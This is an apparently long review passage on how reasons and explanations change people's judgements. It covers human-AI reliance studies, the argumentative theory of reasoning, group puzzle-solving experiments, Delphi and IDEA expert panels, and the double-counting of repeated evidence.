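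Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to them. But the average effect might also be near zero because it combines explanations that make answers easy to check with others that merely persuade. Vaccaro and colleagues say they had too few studies to detect such interactions.

The averages do not separate overreliance from underreliance, but results from individual experiments can show which error matters more. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people alone with 55 per cent, and people using the system with 69 per cent. People must have replaced the system's right answers with wrong ones more often than they corrected its wrong answers, by 4 percentage points. In a bird-identification task with an equally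 accurate system, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help, so they corrected wrong answers more often than they replaced right ones, by 17 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the system.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later, automated version of the same researchers' analysis, covers only generative AI and reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI help did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

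That result supports explanations less strongly than it seems to, because people may simply have followed a more accurate system more often. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report that explanations helped people and AI together beat the better of the two working alone. They call the finding exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks.

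### Readers who avoid the reasons

Explanations can also reveal facts about a decision that are unrelated to its accuracy. In the main experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and used an AI system's predictions of default to decide whether to approve real $10,000 loans. Some explanations revealed that the system had marked applicants down for being female or non-White. Participants who saw this were more likely to override the recommendation, even though following it would have maximized profit. They could believe the prediction and still object to its basis, so this is not underreliance in the usual sense.

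When participants' bonuses depended on loan repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these were purely financial or when the applicants' demographic details were hidden. This suggests they were trying not to learn about discrimination that could cost them money to correct. If a bank provides explanations only on request, loan officers whose bonuses depend on repayment may never see the ones that would have changed their decisions.

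## Exchanging arguments in groups

Readers in Kim and colleagues' experiment and listeners in the one by Graeber and colleagues each received one explanation and could not reply to it. Members of a group, however, can object, ask for a better reason and offer their own. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that human reasoning evolved for this kind of exchange. If so, a group may reach accurate decisions even if every member is rationalizing.

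### Why reasoning might be one-sided

Mercier and Sperber's *Why do humans reason?* (2011) starts from the observation that listeners gain from what others tell them but risk being misled by mistaken or dishonest speakers. A listener can protect herself by rejecting claims that conflict with her beliefs unless she trusts the source, but she will then miss some true ones. A speaker she doesn't trust can still persuade her by starting from premises she accepts and showing that the conclusion follows. According to this *argumentative theory*, the main function of reasoning is to produce such arguments and to assess other people's.

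People should then reason differently when they argue than when they listen. Someone who wants to convince others looks for arguments for her own side, and can begin with weak ones because nobody has challenged them yet. A listener who wants to be right should be harder to satisfy. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018) about their book *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber call people biased and lazy when they produce reasons, and more objective and demanding when they evaluate other people's.

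On this view, post-hoc rationalization can be useful to a group. A person working alone would have to look for arguments for every possible solution. In a group, the member who favours a solution, and often knows most about it, can argue for it while the others test her arguments. Mercier and Sperber call this a division of cognitive labour.

How well exchanging arguments works may depend on how long the exchange lasts. In the earlier example of selective reporting, two favourable items chosen from ten told the reader almost nothing. An opponent with the same ten items could usually reply with two unfavourable ones, so a listener would have learned little after one round. If both sides continue until they run out, the listener hears all ten items and can count how many favour each side. A proof that the listener can check settles the matter sooner.

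### Four cards, a bat and a ball

In the psychologist Peter Wason's *selection task*, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many choose the E and the 4. The right answer is the E and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 4 could break it.

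Only about 10 to 20 per cent of people solve the Wason selection task alone. In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 70 to 80 per cent solved it after discussing it in small groups. At the individual rates, a group of five would include a solver only 41 to 67 per cent of the time, so some groups probably worked out the answer together. Later experiments found smaller gains, from 9 to 50 per cent in one and from 20 to 63 per cent in another.

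Trouche, Sander and Mercier, in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), tested whether solvers persuade others simply by being more confident. They used problems that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. After answering, 42 students in Paris read another participant's argument, printed without any sign of how confident its author was. Students changed their answers in 18 of the 40 cases where they were wrong and the argument was right, and in none of the 35 cases where they were right and the argument was wrong. At these rates, exchanging arguments cannot lower accuracy, however often the other person is wrong.

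The next experiment used a puzzle about three people. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that it depends on Linda. Of 166 people who gave that answer, 39 per cent switched after reading the argument. The more confident half switched slightly more often than the less confident half (42 and 36 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers changed the question so that the argument no longer worked, it persuaded only one of 26 people who had the right answer. People therefore seem to have followed the argument's logic and not just its wording.

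Groups of Swiss students then discussed the puzzle face to face, and the share with the right answer rose from 22 to 63 per cent. All 11 groups that included a solver adopted the solver's answer, although in four of them the most confident member had been wrong. The researchers had excluded one group that rejected its solver's answer because it thought widowed people might count as neither married nor unmarried. Including that group would make the result 11 out of 12.

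Trouche and colleagues deliberately chose problems where arguments were most likely to prevail. They cite a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs adopted the wrong answer. In 2013, Aramovich and Larson found that people who were the only ones in their group with the right answer sometimes failed to speak up because they lacked confidence. Structured anonymous exchange, as in the Delphi method, may help such people contribute.

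### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

People might reject others' arguments more often than their own simply because the others' arguments are worse. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, removed this difference in quality by adapting the choice blindness method. They asked 237 people to solve five logic problems and justify each answer. Participants then saw each problem again with what was supposedly another person's answer and argument, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and attributed a different answer to the participant.

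About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed. Of the 108 the researchers treated as not having noticed, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for invalid answers and 41 per cent of those for valid ones. In a second experiment, the overall rejection rate was 58 per cent.

People were more critical of the same argument when they thought it came from someone else, but they were still far from reliable. They accepted 59 per cent of the arguments for valid answers and 34 per cent of those for invalid ones, so their acceptance of an argument had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7 in favour of its conclusion. Discover magazine reports that the people who noticed the trick tended to have done well on the problems, so those who remained may have been paying little attention. Inattention could explain why they kept the answer attributed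 to them, but it does not easily explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

### Seeing answers without arguments

In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) gave the bat-and-ball problem and the Linda problem to 226 students in 12 groups averaging 19 people. All the students could look at their neighbours' answers. Half the groups could also discuss them, while the others had to stay silent.

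Seeing the answers did not speed up improvement on either problem. With discussion, the right answer spread quickly, including in one group where only 2 of 14 students had it at first. In another group, no one had the right answer when the discussion began, and the group kept the wrong one.

In further experiments, people answered the puzzle alone and then received different kinds of information. The table shows how many of those who first gave the usual wrong answer switched to the right one.

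| What they received | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|
| News that 45 of 50 people had given the right answer | 0% |
| The same news, with an argument for each answer | 62% |
| News that only 5 of 50 had given the right answer, with an argument for each | 47% |
| The experimenters' word that the answer was right | 39% |
| The experimenters' word and an argument | 78% |

The difference between 62 and 47 per cent was not statistically significant. Arguments had a large effect even though people were free to reject them, whereas the majority's answer alone had none. An authority's word persuaded some people, but only about a third of them could give a complete argument for the answer afterwards.

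A person who understands an argument can pass it on. Claidière and colleagues had people write down the argument that had convinced them, and gave only complete and correct arguments to the next participants, for eight generations. The arguments remained equally persuasive, partly because people reconstructed them instead of copying them. Of the 26 people convinced by an incomplete argument, 18 wrote a complete one. However, the experiment does not show that arguments would be preserved if the researchers had not selected which ones to pass on.

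They also simulated a population in which 10 per cent of each generation finds the answer alone. Everyone else hears one argument from the previous generation. If it is correct, they understand it and can repeat it with probability t. The share with the correct argument settles at

p = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9t)

If t is 0.5, only 18 per cent end up with the correct argument, and even if t is 0.9, only 53 per cent do. If people hear three arguments instead of one, about half end up with the correct argument when t is 0.5. The simulation assumes that people never give up a right answer because of a bad argument, which was true in these experiments but not for Graeber and colleagues' finance questions.

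### Debating before averaging

People can rarely prove that they are right about estimates such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, but averaging many independent guesses works well because individual errors partly cancel. Mercier and Claidière, in *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?* (2022), explain that discussion might reduce the accuracy of the average because it tends to make opinions less diverse and less independent. Discussion can still improve individual answers in small groups.

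Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, studied both effects in an audience of 5,180 people. Each person answered general-knowledge questions alone. Some then formed 280 groups of five, which had a minute per question to agree on an answer. Averaging everyone's first answers reduced the error by 52 per cent compared with individual estimates. The average of the groups' answers was about 49 per cent more accurate than the average of those first answers. Combining the answers of four groups, or 20 people, was more accurate than averaging those of thousands of individuals.

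If n people share a common error b and their independent errors have variance v, the expected squared error of their average is

b² + v/n

With thousands of people, v/n is almost zero, so adding more people hardly helps. Four groups could do better only by reducing b, the error that most people share. They might have done this by exchanging arguments or by dropping wild guesses that distort an average. According to Delaware Public Media, groups most often reported that they had "shared arguments and reasoned together", but people explain their own choices poorly, so such reports are weak evidence. The groups also debated separately, so one group's mistake could not spread to the others.

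### When nobody argues the other side

*Reasoning and Argumentation*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, concludes that discussion improves performance when group members have common incentives but disagree about something. For puzzles, someone must also be able to demonstrate the right answer, which takes ability, motivation and time.

People may not need common incentives if they lose money by their own mistakes. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced discussion of Wason's task with competitive auctions, in which participants' interests conflicted. People learned as much in the auctions as in ordinary groups, which the researchers attribute to feedback from payoffs and the pooling of information. When advisers are paid to change an investor's estimate, as some were in Barron and Fries's experiment, their payoffs don't correct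 their mistakes in this way.

When people who already lean the same way discuss an issue, their views can become more extreme, an effect called *group polarization*. Mercier and Sperber explain that each member contributes arguments for the shared view and nobody examines them critically. They consider polarization a product of artificial settings, because people who agree would not normally start a debate. But their examples of such settings include juries and committees, which make many important decisions.

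A more extreme view can be justified if members have independent evidence. Suppose five doctors favour the same treatment and each gives a different argument. If each argument has a likelihood ratio of 3, together they multiply the odds by 243. The discussion might sound the same if each doctor was willing to try 20 arguments to find a strong one, as in the earlier example. Each argument's likelihood ratio would then be only 1.14, and together they would multiply the odds by about 1.9.

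Agreement can also keep useful evidence out of the discussion. In a *hidden profile*, the evidence as a whole favours one option, but each member's share of it favours another. Suppose three doctors all know the same two advantages of treatment A. Treatment B has three equally important advantages, but each doctor knows a different one. Each doctor sees two reasons for A and one for B, so all three prefer A, although B has more advantages overall.

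In discussion, evidence that everyone has is more likely to come up than evidence that only one person has, so talking may not solve the problem. If each doctor mentions each item she knows with probability 0.3, the group will hear a given advantage of A with probability 1 − 0.7³, or 66 per cent, and a given advantage of B with probability 30 per cent. All three advantages of B will come up less than 3 per cent of the time. Doctors who want to justify their preference for A will mention B's advantages even less often. Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated the problem in 1985 with students choosing among candidates for student president. In 2006, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and others found that groups solved hidden profiles more often when members initially disagreed, even if nobody favoured the best option.

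### Did reasoning evolve for argument?

In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011), the psychologist Jonathan Evans accepts that people often construct arguments for conclusions they reached by intuition, and that reasoning may have evolved mainly for argument. But he maintains that people later came to use it for reflective thinking and for decisions with serious consequences. Mercier and Sperber had already granted in their article that reasoning can have several useful effects. They claim only that its features fit argument best, and point out that solitary reasoning tends to justify intuitions instead of correcting them. They admit that there can hardly be any archaeological evidence of argument in early human groups, so they base their case on how people reason now.

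A 1979 experiment by Lord and others is harder to reconcile with the theory. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies with nearly identical methods, and rated those that contradicted their views as much worse. Their evaluation seems biased, while the theory predicts that it should be fairly objective. Mercier and Sperber reply that these people were really producing arguments against a conclusion they already rejected. They may be right, but the theory becomes difficult to test if any biased evaluation can count as production. Their explanation also makes the theory less reassuring about groups, since members who disagree usually have opinions to defend.

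The theory must also explain why so many people think of reasoning as a solitary activity. Mercier and Sperber (2019) suggest that humans are good at arguing but bad at thinking about argument in the abstract. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, by Mercier, Trouche and colleagues, reports six studies in which people estimated how well individuals and groups would do on Wason's task. Most people, including specialists, underestimated how much discussion would help. If managers make the same mistake, they may collect votes from people who would have done better by exchanging reasons.

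## Delphi and structured expert elicitation

Managers can collect experts' reasons in writing to avoid the pressures of a meeting. The best-known procedure for this is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Panel members do not meet and do not know who wrote what. They see the others' estimates, and sometimes the reasons for them, and then revise their own estimates in private. A researcher can therefore show one panel only the estimates and another the reasons as well, and compare how much each panel's estimates improve.

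### How a panel works

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the steps of a Delphi study. A facilitator sends each expert a questionnaire, which might ask for the date by which an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening. The experts answer privately, and the facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers, usually the median and quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter). The experts then answer again. In the classical version, those whose answers fall outside the quartiles may have to explain, anonymously, why they disagree with the majority. The rounds end when the answers stabilize. The facilitator then takes the mean or median of the final answers as the panel's judgement, weighting each expert equally.

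Many laboratory studies of Delphi feed back only average estimates, without the participants' reasons. Rowe and Wright recommend feeding back both. They also tentatively advise collecting reasons from every expert, because experts who give similar estimates may have different reasons for them.

Anonymity hides who holds an opinion but not how many people hold it. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, conclude from research on social influence that panel members still feel some pressure towards consensus. They add that an expert's confidence may signal her status rather than her expertise.

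### Which members have to move

Experts' answers usually converge over the rounds, but convergence alone does not make a panel more accurate. Suppose three doctors estimate that a hospital will need 110, 120 and 160 beds next Monday, and it turns out to need 100. The facilitator tells them their average, 130, and each moves halfway towards it, to 120, 125 and 145. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates has halved, but the average is still 30 beds too high.

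The outcome changes if only one of them moves halfway.

| Who revises | Estimates afterwards | Panel's average | Panel's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 110, 120, 160 | 130 | 30 |
| All three | 120, 125, 145 | 130 | 30 |
| Only the least accurate doctor | 110, 120, 145 | 125 | 25 |
| Only the most accurate doctor | 120, 120, 160 | 133.3 | 33.3 |

In general,

change in the average = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ (x̄ − xᵢ)

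where n is the number of experts, xᵢ is an expert's first estimate, x̄ is the panel's first average and wᵢ is the fraction of the distance to that average that she moves. If everyone moves by the same fraction, the sum is zero, because the distances above and below the average cancel. The average shifts only if people on one side of it move further than people on the other.

According to the *theory of errors*, Delphi works because the less accurate members change their estimates most, while the more accurate ones keep theirs. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, argue that written reasons should encourage this. From the estimates alone, the doctor who said 160 can see that she is far from the others, but not whether she or they should change. If the doctor who said 110 explains that Monday is a public holiday with no planned operations, the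 other two can see why their estimates are too high.

The theory needs one qualification, because one member's error may offset the errors of others. If the doctors had said 70, 120 and 125, their average would have been 105, only 5 beds too high. The doctor who said 70 is the least accurate, but if she moved halfway to the average, her own estimate would improve while the panel's average would rise to about 111, making it less accurate. Researchers who scored only individual estimates would count this as a success.

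### Averages against reasons

Rowe and Wright count 12 studies in which Delphi panels did better than a simple average of people's separate estimates, two in which they did worse and two that found no real difference. This count somewhat overstates the evidence for Delphi, because only five of the 12 reported significant gains, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. Some studies also compare a panel's last round with its own first round, so people may have improved just by thinking about the question twice. Sackman had earlier concluded in *Delphi Assessment* (1974) that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated.

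To rule out the possibility that estimates improve just because people revise them, researchers need a control group whose members revise without learning anything about the others' estimates. Rowe and Wright cite two studies from the 1980s with such a group, in which feedback either made no difference or did harm. They blame the kind of feedback, which in most Delphi experiments has been a mean or median with no arguments.

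*The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996) reports an experiment in which participants forecast economic and political events and then had a chance to revise their forecasts. Some received no feedback, some saw means and medians, and some read other people's reasons without any averages. Accuracy rose in all three groups, but it rose most among those who read reasons.

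Those who read reasons were also the least inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. People in the other two conditions made larger changes, which did not tend to bring them closer to the truth. Accuracy rose somewhat in those conditions too, so the difference is one of degree. Rowe and Wright infer that reasons change opinions less than social pressure does, but more usefully.

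The result differs from that of Graeber and colleagues' finance experiment, where hearing an explanation made listeners more willing to adopt the speaker's answer. One possible cause is that Graeber's listeners always learned the speaker's answer, whereas Rowe and Wright removed the averages when they supplied the reasons. The benefit might therefore have come partly from hiding where the majority stood, rather than entirely from the reasons.

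A 1974 study by Best used a cleaner design that compared averages alone with averages plus reasons. Rowe and Wright cite it as some evidence that adding reasons makes judgements more accurate. An earlier experiment at RAND had a similar result. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, asked two groups 20 general-knowledge questions and varied what they saw before revising their answers. Feeding back individual percentiles was no better than feeding back the median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles significantly improved accuracy, and people changed more of their answers. But the experimenters supplied the fact, and a panel member defending an estimate may offer a less relevant one, or choose one because it supports her estimate.

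One of the two studies from the 1980s, by Boje and Murnighan, did circulate reasons. Groups of three, seven and eleven people answered four questions, giving one supporting fact or reason with each answer. The groups became less accurate over the rounds on three of the four questions. Rowe and Wright suspect that no form of feedback would have worked with this combination of participants and questions. The study was also small, with at most seven groups of any one size, so it is weak evidence against circulating reasons. Best's study, which supports circulating them, is also limited evidence.

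Reasons can add information only if some panel members know things that others do not. In a 1990 study by Sniezek, all the panel members had the same information, and Delphi did no better than a plain average. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter too. In a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it.

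### Eighteen rationales and little movement

Bolger and colleagues tested the effect of other people's reasons without assembling real panels, which are expensive to recruit. They first had 30 people answer ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, such as whether China and the United States would resume trade talks, and give reasons. Another 252 people then answered the same questions. After each answer, they read 6 to 18 answers with reasons from the first group and could change their minds. Whichever answer a person gave, two thirds of the answers they then read contradicted it.

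Participants changed at most slightly more than one in ten of their answers, and about as many changes were for the worse as for the better. On one question, changes for the worse clearly outnumbered changes for the better. Reading three different arguments for each side did not change people's minds more often than reading one argument in several wordings. Participants who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often.

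Bolger and colleagues see this as an example of people giving too little weight to others' opinions. In this experiment, however, participants were often better off keeping their first answer. On eight of the ten questions, most participants started with the right answer, and on the other two they were evenly split. The experimenters always constructed the majority to oppose the participant, so it was wrong whenever the participant was right. Participants could have judged which answer was better only from the content of the reasons.

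The equal numbers of good and bad changes do not show that the reasons did any good, because people who ignored the reasons and answered afresh could produce the same pattern. Suppose 70 per cent of first answers to a question are right, and each new answer has the same 70 per cent chance of being right. Then 0.7 × 0.3, or 21 per cent, of people would go from right to wrong, and another 21 per cent from wrong to right. Those who started with a wrong answer would switch more than twice as often as those who started with a right one, even though the reasons had no effect.

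No participant saw the answers without the reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether the reasons encouraged people to change their answers or discouraged them. It does show that giving people many reasons does not guarantee better forecasts. The researchers note that forecasting may be an especially hard test, because an event can fail to happen even when the best arguments available beforehand pointed to it.

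They also suspected that long lists of reasons overloaded some participants. Belton, Wright and colleagues, in *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, report how demanding people found what appears to be the same experiment. The median rating was 53 out of 100, about the same as for ordinary computer tasks in other studies, and it did not rise significantly with the number of answers people read. Those who read 18 answers did find the task harder when the arguments varied than when the answers repeated a single point. Overload therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason so few people changed their minds.

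Confidence might show members who is better informed, even if reasons don't. Bolger, Stranieri and colleagues (2011) studied forecasts of Australian rules football in *Does the Delphi process lead to increased accuracy in group-based judgmental forecasts*. According to the 2023 paper, the results supported the view that accuracy improves only if the members who are less confident than the rest are the ones who change their forecasts. The football study measured accuracy against expert pundits' expectations, not match scores. In the 2023 experiment, people who were less confident in their first answers were no more likely to change them, though nobody saw how confident the others were.

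Some comparisons of feedback do not measure accuracy. Meijering and Tobi (2016) split a real panel in half, gave one half summary statistics with rationales and the other half rationales alone, and recorded how many experts dropped out, how far opinions changed and how much agreement increased. Such measures are practical when the questions have no known answer, but more agreement need not mean a better estimate, as the example of the three doctors shows. Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that people are most likely to be right to change their minds when their group has varied members and protects minority opinions.

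### Talking between two private estimates

Because written feedback does not let an expert ask what a colleague meant, some procedures let the experts talk between two rounds of private estimates. Rowe and Wright compare Delphi with one of these, the nominal group technique. Two studies found the nominal group technique more accurate, three found no notable difference and one favoured Delphi. Rowe and Wright suggest that conversation may give too much weight to the most vocal or eloquent members, which is also a danger in unstructured face-to-face discussion.

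The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a more recent procedure of this kind. Experts first look into the question and answer it privately. For a quantity, each gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. A facilitator then shows everyone the anonymous answers and leads a discussion of why they differ. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, not to reach agreement. Afterward, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

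In a 2018 guide for conservation researchers, Victoria Hemming and others say that the protocol makes expert judgements more accurate. That may well be true of the protocol as a whole, but it leaves open how much the reasons contribute. Between their first and second estimates, the experts see each other's numbers, hear each other's reasons and have time to reconsider. Separating these effects would require a comparison group that saw only the numbers.

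Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had much longer to persuade one another. For several months in 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Some were specialists in these risks, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. The organizers offered incentives for forecasting, good explanations and persuading others. Paying people for honest reasons is itself difficult, and *Tell Me Why* (2025) proposes a mechanism for doing it.

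The participants exchanged millions of words, but their forecasts hardly converged. They disagreed most about artificial intelligence. The median specialist put the chance that it would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The odds differ by a factor of about 8, so a superforecaster who treated the specialists' reasons as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 would have come to agree with them. Most evidently gave those reasons far less weight.

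The lack of movement may mean that the reasons contained little that the other side did not already know, or that each side discounted them too heavily. The tournament cannot show which explanation is right, because it had no comparison group that saw only the forecasts and because the extinction questions will not be settled before 2100 unless extinction happens first.

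## Counting a repeated argument more than once

A panel member who reads ten rationales has to work out how many separate pieces of evidence they contain. Suppose a laboratory test points to the better of two treatments 70 per cent of the time. Three doctors read the same result, and all tell the same colleague that it favours treatment A. If he started with even odds, he should now be 70 per cent confident in A, because he has heard about only one test. The doctors may all have reported their reasons faithfully, but if he takes their reports for three independent tests, he multiplies even odds by 7/3 three times, which gives 343:27, or about 93 per cent.

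The hidden profile described earlier has the same problem. If each of the three doctors listed everything she knew, a listener who counted every mention would count six points for A and three for B, although there are only two different points for A and three for B. Language models can also agree because they learned the same mistake from similar text, in which case their agreement is repetition.

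### Why the best-connected person has most influence

DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call the failure to account for repetition *persuasion bias*. In their model, people talk repeatedly to the same contacts and form new opinions by averaging what they hear. Averaging independent estimates once is sensible, but people go wrong when they average the revised estimates as if those were new evidence.

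Suppose three doctors estimate how many beds a hospital will need. One of them talks to both of the others, who never talk to each other. She gives all three estimates equal weight, while each of the others averages their own estimate with hers. Their first estimates are equally reliable, so the best combined answer is the plain average, 105.

| Round | Central doctor | Second doctor | Third doctor |
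|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 140 | 105 | 70 |
| 1 | 105 | 122.5 | 105 |
| 2 | 110.8 | 113.8 | 105 |
| 3 | 109.9 | 112.3 | 107.9 |
| Long run | 110 | 110 | 110 |

The central doctor has the right answer after one round, and the others would do best to copy it. But she averages again, and her own first estimate has half the weight in the 122.5 she now hears from the second doctor.

A person's long-run influence is the weight that each member gives her, multiplied by that member's own influence and added up. If c is the central doctor's influence and s is that of each of the others, then

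c = c/3 + s/2 + s/2 and s = c/3 + s/2

The three shares add up to 1, so c is 3/7 and s is 2/7, instead of 1/3 each. The central doctor's extra influence comes only from her position, because her first estimate was no better than the others'.

The distortion is small here but grows with the group. If the central doctor had 20 contacts and everyone followed the same rules, her first estimate would still have 34 per cent of the influence, and each of the others would have about 3 per cent. If their errors are independent and equally large, the number all 21 doctors finally agree on is only about as reliable as the average of seven separate estimates. DeMarzo and colleagues also show that persuasion bias makes people's opinions on many issues line up along a single left–right spectrum.

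### Removing a shared source

People might average in this way only because they don't know who has talked to whom. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested people who knew exactly how their information overlapped. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container and earned more for accuracy. Four computers each produced an independent estimate. One group of 47 people saw all four estimates. Another 47 saw computer A's estimate and the averages of A with B, A with C and A with D. Everyone had to answer control questions about how the messages arose before starting.

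In one task the four estimates were 12 (from computer A), 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Each of the last three numbers was the average of 12 and a hidden estimate, so the group could recover the hidden estimate by doubling the number and subtracting 12. Simply averaging the four numbers they saw gives 9.88, with computer A's estimate getting 62.5 per cent of the weight instead of 25.

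The researchers scored answers from 0 for the correct estimate to 1 for averaging the messages without correcting for the overlap. Enke and Zimmermann's online appendix gives a median score of 0.68 for the group with overlapping messages and 0.05 for the other group. Most people corrected for the overlap either fully or hardly at all, much like the participants in Enke's experiment on missing numbers. Higher payments made almost no difference.

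Participants seem to have had more trouble noticing the repetition than doing the arithmetic. The median score fell to 0.00 when they had only two messages to combine, and rose to 0.25 when there were more messages but the calculation was just as easy. Most participants also answered correctly when they worked with both overlapping and separate messages, which drew their attention to the difference. A reader with many notes may therefore miss a repetition that he could easily have corrected.

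### When people can name their source

People can avoid double-counting more easily in conversation, because they can say where a claim came from. Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015) studied this in *Treasure Hunt* with 789 students at a private US university. The students had four days to answer three questions about an imaginary treasure, such as whether Julius Caesar or Napoleon had found it. Anyone with three right answers won cinema tickets. Each student received a suggested answer to each question, with a 57.5 per cent chance of being right. Students could discuss the game with others and reported whom they had talked to. Of their final answers, 61.3 per cent were right, compared with 55.0 per cent of the suggestions.

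If students double-counted, a suggestion that could reach them by several routes should have influenced them more. The table shows the influence of another student's suggestion, where a student's own suggestion counts as 1. A direct partner is someone the student talked to, and an indirect partner is someone who talked to a direct partner but not to the student. Each extra route runs through one other person.

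| Extra routes | Influence of a direct partner | Influence of an indirect partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 4 or more | 0.43 | 0.41 |

The last column can be explained without double-counting. The researchers estimate that students passed on what they had heard from someone else only about 20 per cent of the time, so an indirect suggestion arrives 20 per cent of the time with one route and at least once 67 per cent of the time with five. A direct partner's suggestion always arrives, so extra routes can only repeat it. If students had counted every repetition, four extra routes would have raised the direct suggestion's influence by about 80 per cent, but the table shows no such rise.

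On a scale where 0 means no double-counting and 1 means counting every repetition, the estimates ranged from 0 to 0.04. The data rule out full double-counting, but some estimates are too imprecise to exclude a moderate amount. Mobius and colleagues think that students probably avoided double-counting by *tagging* each suggestion with the name of the person who had received it, but this is an inference because nobody recorded the conversations. Repetition by the same person may increase influence. Partners who talked more than once had more influence (0.64 compared with 0.39), but the difference was only marginally significant and may reflect how students reported their conversations.

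In the experiments reported in *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (Fränken, Valentin and colleagues, 2024), participants had to work out whether they were on a planet where two thirds of the fish were blue or one where two thirds were red. Over ten rounds, they occasionally caught a fish, and they saw how two other players, B and C, rated the two possibilities on a seven-point scale. They never saw the fish that B and C caught.

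In the first experiment, a computer played B and C. Some participants learned that C could see B's ratings, which meant that C's ratings partly repeated B's. After adjusting for this repetition, the evidence favoured the red planet, but only 34 per cent of these participants chose red in the last round. Across the whole experiment, a model that took every rating at face value best described 48 per cent of people, and a model that adjusted for who could see whom best described 24 per cent. Both models allowed for people's tendency to repeat their previous answer. In a second experiment with three human players, the figures were 62 and 10 per cent when C could see B, but only 21 people were in that condition.

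Ignoring the overlap was sometimes harmless. In a third experiment, participants guessed who could see whom. When C could see B, the model that adjusted for overlap slightly favoured the wrong planet, because it was built on the assumption that the other players reasoned ideally. The participants' average rating favoured the right planet, although just under half of them chose it.

Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might have reasoned better if they had received more than ratings. Mobius and colleagues similarly note that earlier laboratory studies, which found double-counting, let people pass on guesses but not where the guesses came from. They add that the students heard few suggestions, so the bias may be worst on the topics people discuss most. It is plausible that tagging messages with their source helps, but no experiment here tests this by comparing the same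 messages with and without a named source.

### How rationales reveal overlap

A rationale can list the separate pieces of evidence behind a belief, as well as name a source. *Tell Me Why* builds a theory of rationales on this idea, modeling each expert's evidence as a sum of pieces, some of which other experts also hold. A stated belief reveals only the total, but a reader who has the rationale can see the pieces and count each one once.

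Suppose two doctors have seen the same test. The first has also seen a scan, and the second has examined the patient. Each of these three pieces of evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Both doctors say they are 50 per cent sure of treatment A, so each must have two pieces that conflict. The scan and the examination must therefore both disagree with the test. But a reader who is told only the doctors' confidence can't tell which treatment the scan and the examination favour, so he stays at 50 per cent. If the doctors list their evidence, he can see which treatment two of the three pieces favour and be 70 per cent confident in it.

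This situation arises in 21 per cent of cases. Across all cases, listing the evidence raises an ideal reader's accuracy from 74.2 to 78.4 per cent. A reader who counted the test twice would see two pieces of evidence on each side and be no better off than before.

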